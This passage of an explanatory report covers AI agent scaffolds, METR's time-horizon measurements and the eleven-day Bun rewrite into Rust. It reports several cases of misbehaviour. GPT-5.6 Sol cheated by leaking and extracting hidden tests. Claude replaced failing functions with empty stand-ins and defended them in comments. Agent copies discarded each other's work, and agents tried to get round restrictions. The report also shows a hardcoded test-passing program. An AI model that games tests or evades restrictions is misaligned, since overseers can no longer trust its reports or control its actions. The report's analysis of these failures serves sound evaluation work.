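Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different view in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They analysed public results for 18 models on eight benchmarks, including scientific programming, web browsing and software repair. Most models had run in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the particular benchmark.

In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Most of the specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. After allowing for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the differences in accuracy than the model did.

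The scaffold's effect varied from model to model. On one benchmark of data-driven science tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Two models kept the same order only about 58% of the time when both changed scaffolds on GAIA, so their ranking depends as much on the scaffold as on the models.

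These comparisons depend heavily on the baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even searching the web. A different baseline could have made the gains look much smaller or larger. The specialised scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their benchmarks. Most of them ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the tasks. The data can't show which part of a scaffold helped.

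Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the eight benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be training its models inside its own scaffold, so that each improves the other, but they say their data cannot establish this. METR's result for Opus 4.5 shows that any such advantage does not extend to every kind of task.

### A large gain on ARC-AGI-2

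A scaffold made a large difference to a reasoning model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows the model a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The company Poetiq built a refinement program for Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, verified that the program raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

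The puzzles suit this method because each comes with example pairs that work like a small set of correct tests. A loop can propose a rule, apply it to the pairs, compare the output with the known answers, and revise the rule until every pair fits. A rule that fits every pair can still be wrong, but the fit is much better evidence than the model's own assessment of its answer. ARC Prize notes that the refinement programs it had seen were specific to one domain, and that any general version would also need a source of feedback.

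For $31, a user could also run Gemini 3 Pro on the same puzzle about 38 times. ARC Prize does not report the score from doing this and using the example pairs to choose among the answers, so the 23-point gain combines the effects of revision and a far larger budget.

### Why the results differ

In METR's two experiments, a more elaborate scaffold brought little benefit, but both started with an agent that could already run commands and see the results. The baseline therefore already included most of the gain from having a scaffold at all. GPT-4 Turbo's largest improvement on SWE-bench Lite likewise came from moving from a single pass to an ordinary shell, without specially designed commands. The measured effects will be much larger in a study that starts from a poor or badly matched scaffold, which probably explains part of the gap between METR's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues.

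The two studies also measured different things. METR gave its agents generous budgets and measured how long a task they could complete, while Gundlach and colleagues looked at accuracy together with price. A scaffold that stops a model from rereading the same files can cut the bill by a large factor without enabling the model to solve any harder tasks, so it could look very valuable in Gundlach's study and worthless in METR's.

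The largest gains on a fixed model came where the scaffold supplied something the model could not produce by thinking longer. Poetiq's program could test a rule against the example pairs. The selection procedures for the programming olympiad ran thousands of programs and compared their behaviour. By contrast, the instructions in Claude Code and Codex to plan or to use a to-do list cover work that a reasoning model may already do in its trace.

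Training can take over some of this work, but only the part that happens in the model's own output. RLEF trained Llama to use error messages it had previously ignored, and o3 wrote its own slow programs to check its fast ones. Both still needed a scaffold to run the code. ARC Prize expects general refinement methods to eventually become part of commercial models, but it expects the best results on particular tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and on verifiers outside the model. For example, a company that wants an agent to repair its billing software can rely on the model's training for the habit of testing, but it has to supply the correct bills to test against.

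## Working unattended on long tasks

An agent that works alone for hours has no user to correct it, so it has to notice its own mistakes. Longer tasks also give it more chances to make them.

### Why length is hard

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 500 steps it is less than 1%.

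Now suppose the agent catches and repairs some of its mistakes. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and r is the share it repairs, the chance of finishing n steps with no mistake left is

$$\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n$$

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 90% of its mistakes (r) completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 500 steps 61% of the time. Repair matters much more in long jobs. It raises the chance of success by about 9 points in a ten-step job, from 90% to 99%, and by 54 points in a 100-step job.

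In its SWE-agent runs, GPT-4 Turbo recovered from only 59% of its streaks of failed edits, far short of catching nine out of ten errors. An agent that made an error on 1% of steps and repaired 59% of them would complete 100 steps about two-thirds of the time. A wrong assumption that triggers no error message is harder to catch than a failed edit.

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others. Real agents depart from this in two ways. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in the history made later ones more likely, so a long job can go worse than the formula predicts. Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always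 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, an agent that tried every task six times would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

### METR's first tests of autonomy

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes METR's first tests of autonomous agents, run that year. The researchers built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks that required skills an AI system would need to acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles. The easiest task was to search a computer's files for a piece of information. Harder ones included installing a language model on a rented server.

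The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, but they consistently failed to get past difficulties. One run of more than 100 actions began with research on a particular person. The main agent passed this job to a helper without mentioning the person's university, and the helper researched someone else with the same name. Because no command had failed, nothing prompted the main agent to go back, and it used the wrong research in its later work.

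These autonomous agents still had human overseers, who checked actions that could affect the outside world before they ran, fixed faults in the team's tools, and overrode the model when it refused part of a task. The overseers generally did not help with the task itself.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that further training of the same models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at these tasks. Later work on post-training confirmed this for programming.

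### Measuring tasks by human time

Twelve tasks are too few to track progress over several years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and takes an average of their successful times. For other tasks it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

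$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

$$T_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR's original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, at 59 and 15 minutes.

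In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below use that method, and the last two come from later measurements.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
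| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | – |

The horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that it doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which correspond to a lower e and a higher r in the formula for long jobs.

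METR's time horizon uses the time a task takes people only as a measure of its difficulty. It is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can run alone, but when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR hires come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

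### From 50% to 80%

A success rate of 50% is too low for most work that nobody will check. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out how much shorter tasks would have to be for higher success rates. He started from the simplest assumption, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

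$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Under this assumption, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR explained in its announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that the model did comparatively well on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of its success rate against task length.

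In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The rate falls if the parameter k is below 1, and k was around 0.6 for every model. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.32^(1/k), or about 0.15. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 but still too high.

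The failure rate can fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 1% failure rate per step, and half are easy, with a 0.1% rate. The average starts at 0.55%. After 100 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so about 71% of the surviving runs are on easy ones, and the average has dropped to 0.36%. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that agents become more careful as they go.

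Some of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 probably came from the measurement. METR later found a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve too shallow. This lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The tasks were also unevenly spread. A reader in the same thread said the model succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were in cybersecurity, but on about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour tasks. Another forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, notes that the suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which models were improving during 2025.

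The estimates become guesswork at higher reliability. Ord notes that the curve Hamilton used gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. This is a serious gap for unattended work, since a company that wants an agent to pay invoices overnight will care far more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

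### The ceiling of the test suite

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. Only five tasks in the suite took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

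The choice of curve matters more because there are so few long tasks. METR corrected its fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined how much other choices could change Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems on which the model did very well.

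In another check, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the 50% estimate. Without them, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

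METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR moved to the enlarged suite. The rise since GPT-4 is still clearly large, since GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes on either suite, but small differences between the newest models are close to meaningless.

### When cheating decides the score

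In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

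The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counts as success | Over 270 h | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding answers that would not exist in a customer's project. METR considers none of the three results robust, and it judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did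 not change its conclusions.

An agent doesn't need to break into anything to satisfy a test without doing the job. Take `can_arrange`, the function that finds the last drop in a list. If the only test is that `[3, 1, 4, 2]` gives 3, this program passes:

```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    if arr == [3, 1, 4, 2]:
        return 3
    return -1
```

A repair loop that stops at the first passing program will accept this one just as it would a real solution. Training can reinforce this behavior if the reward depends only on the tests, because a program like this gets the same reward as a real solution. Gehring and colleagues kept some tests private during training for this reason. METR's examples show that hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent can find a way to read them.

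Long unattended runs make the problem worse because nobody is watching when the agent starts trying to pass the test instead of doing what was requested. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may behave differently in another company's scaffold.

### Eleven days on Bun

The largest well-documented job of this kind is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust to get rid of a recurring class of memory bugs that Rust's compiler rejects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

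Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He then ran a trial on three files before moving on to all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy did a piece of work, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner lists real bugs they caught, but he didn't compare this setup with review in the writer's own session, which did about as well in Song's experiment.

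According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, but none of it worked yet. Further workflows worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, then failing tests. Two days after the first full run of the automated tests, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six platforms.

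For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' output looking for problems, which he usually fixed by changing the instructions instead of the code. Early on, one copy of Claude ran a command that set aside unsaved changes and another ran one that discarded them, so the copies were undoing one another's work. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. It also began adding long comments to defend such workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

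Bun suited this method unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests, which make more than a million checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version added a file to a list inside an `assert`, which checks that something is true. The Rust version did the same inside `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users receive, so the file was never added to the list and pages in some projects stopped reloading properly. The mistake was easy to miss because the version for developers still worked.

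The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each. The comparison relies on his guess about a project he says the team would never have done by hand, and it leaves out his own time. The project is strong evidence that agents can complete a very large job under supervision. But Sumner had to step in several times in the first few days, so it is weak evidence of what they would have produced without him.

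### Work that passes and work worth keeping

A project's maintainers may reject a change that passes its tests if, for example, it is hard to read, duplicates existing code, or solves the problem in a way that will cause trouble later. METR reports that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and tried to beat it. METR judged that the maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR measured them again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest run will seem to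 improve even if no change helps.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements but soon stopped finding more. METR estimated the budget above which a person would achieve more than the agent for the same money, and it ranged from $0 to about $3,000 across the six runs. Leaving an agent running for longer therefore didn't replace human work on this problem. The dollar figures are rough because METR based the human side of the comparison on interviews with two contributors and thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments. More efficient experiments would lower the cost, but METR doubts they would increase the agents' largest speed-up.

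Someone has to find out which contributions belong to the acceptable 70%, and this takes time that the agent can't save. Suppose a job would take a person H hours by hand, reviewing the agent's version takes V hours, and the reviewer accepts it with probability a. If the person does rejected jobs from scratch, the expected time is

$$V+(1-a)H$$

The agent saves time only if a, the share of versions the reviewer accepts, is greater than V/H, where V is the time needed to review a version and H is the time a person would need to do the job. For a four-hour job that takes half an hour to review, the reviewer has to accept more than one version in eight. If the review takes three hours, the reviewer has to accept more than three in four. Better agents raise a, and clearer, smaller changes lower V, but faster agents don't affect this condition. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never accepts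 bad work, which becomes less realistic as the volume of work to review grows.

Reviewing all the code by hand is impractical on a project the size of Bun. The port added just over a million lines, and reading them once at 500 lines an hour would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner read a good deal of the code next to the original, but he mainly checked that the reviewing copies of Claude were catching real differences and enforcing the guide, and he relied on tests to check the code itself. After the merge, the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a program that continuously feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs this finds, about 15 by the time Sumner wrote, and people review them.

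### Degrees of autonomy

"Unattended" can describe very different arrangements. Three questions separate them: who sets the goal, who checks the result, and who can stop the run.

| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Checks the result | Can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AutoGPT | User | GPT-4 and the user | User, at every cycle |
| BabyAGI | User, with further tasks from the model | Nobody, unless the user reads it | User |
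| METR's 2023 tests | Researchers | A person, at the end | Overseer, during the run |
| SWE-agent on SWE-bench | Author of the issue | Hidden tests | Spending limit, or the model by submitting |
| The Bun port | Sumner | Tests, other copies of Claude, and Sumner | Sumner |

More autonomy in this sense doesn't mean more ability. BabyAGI let the model choose its own tasks in 2023 and produced little of value, while the Bun port produced a working program under much closer control. A time horizon measures what an agent can do, but how much freedom the agent should have also depends on how much damage a failure would cause and how soon someone would notice.

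The ability to stop a run is of little use if the agents work faster than anyone can follow. In the busiest hour of the Bun port, the agents recorded 695 sets of changes. Sumner began with written rules about which commands they could use. But some of Bun's tests deliberately exhaust a computer's resources, and for those he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit the processor time and memory they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

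Agents also acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation included attempts to get round restrictions. For actions that can do lasting harm, limits that the operating system enforces are safer than instructions because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

An agent can also have different degrees of autonomy within a single run. In METR's 2023 tests, the agents searched files and wrote code freely, but an overseer often had to approve actions that would affect the outside world. A company could similarly let an agent edit and test a copy of its billing software all night, but require a person's approval before any change reaches customers' accounts.
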